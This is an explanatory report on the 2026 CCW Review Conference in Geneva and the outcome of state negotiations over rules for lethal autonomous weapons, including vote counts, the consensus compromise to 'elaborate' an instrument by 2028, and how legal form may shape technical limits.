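Most governments wanted the Review Conference of the CCW, held in Geneva in November 2026, to start work on binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported growing support for using the expert group's text as a starting point. A comparable joint statement in September 2025 had come from 42 countries. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the adopted text as a sufficient starting point, though it fell short of the progress made in the talks.

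Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described a plan that would have satisfied many of these governments. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a "draft protocol", the form in which the CCW adopts binding rules. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Some of the 163 may not support binding caps, because an "instrument" is not necessarily a treaty.

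The conference works by consensus, so the majority could not adopt the plan on its own. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. On 21 November, the parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished.

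As part of the compromise, some countries objected to the verb "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but could regulate. Switzerland called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

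Governments may find it easier to agree on technical limits if they decide the legal form last, because a delegation can accept a clause on duration or recall without yet knowing whether it will be law. But cautious governments may instead weaken every clause in case the text becomes binding. Under the consensus rule, a single state could still block a protocol in 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

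Voluntary limits would still be of some use to a court. If armed forces routinely set a time limit, a geographical boundary and a maximum number of engagements, a commander who set none would find it harder to argue that these precautions were not feasible.
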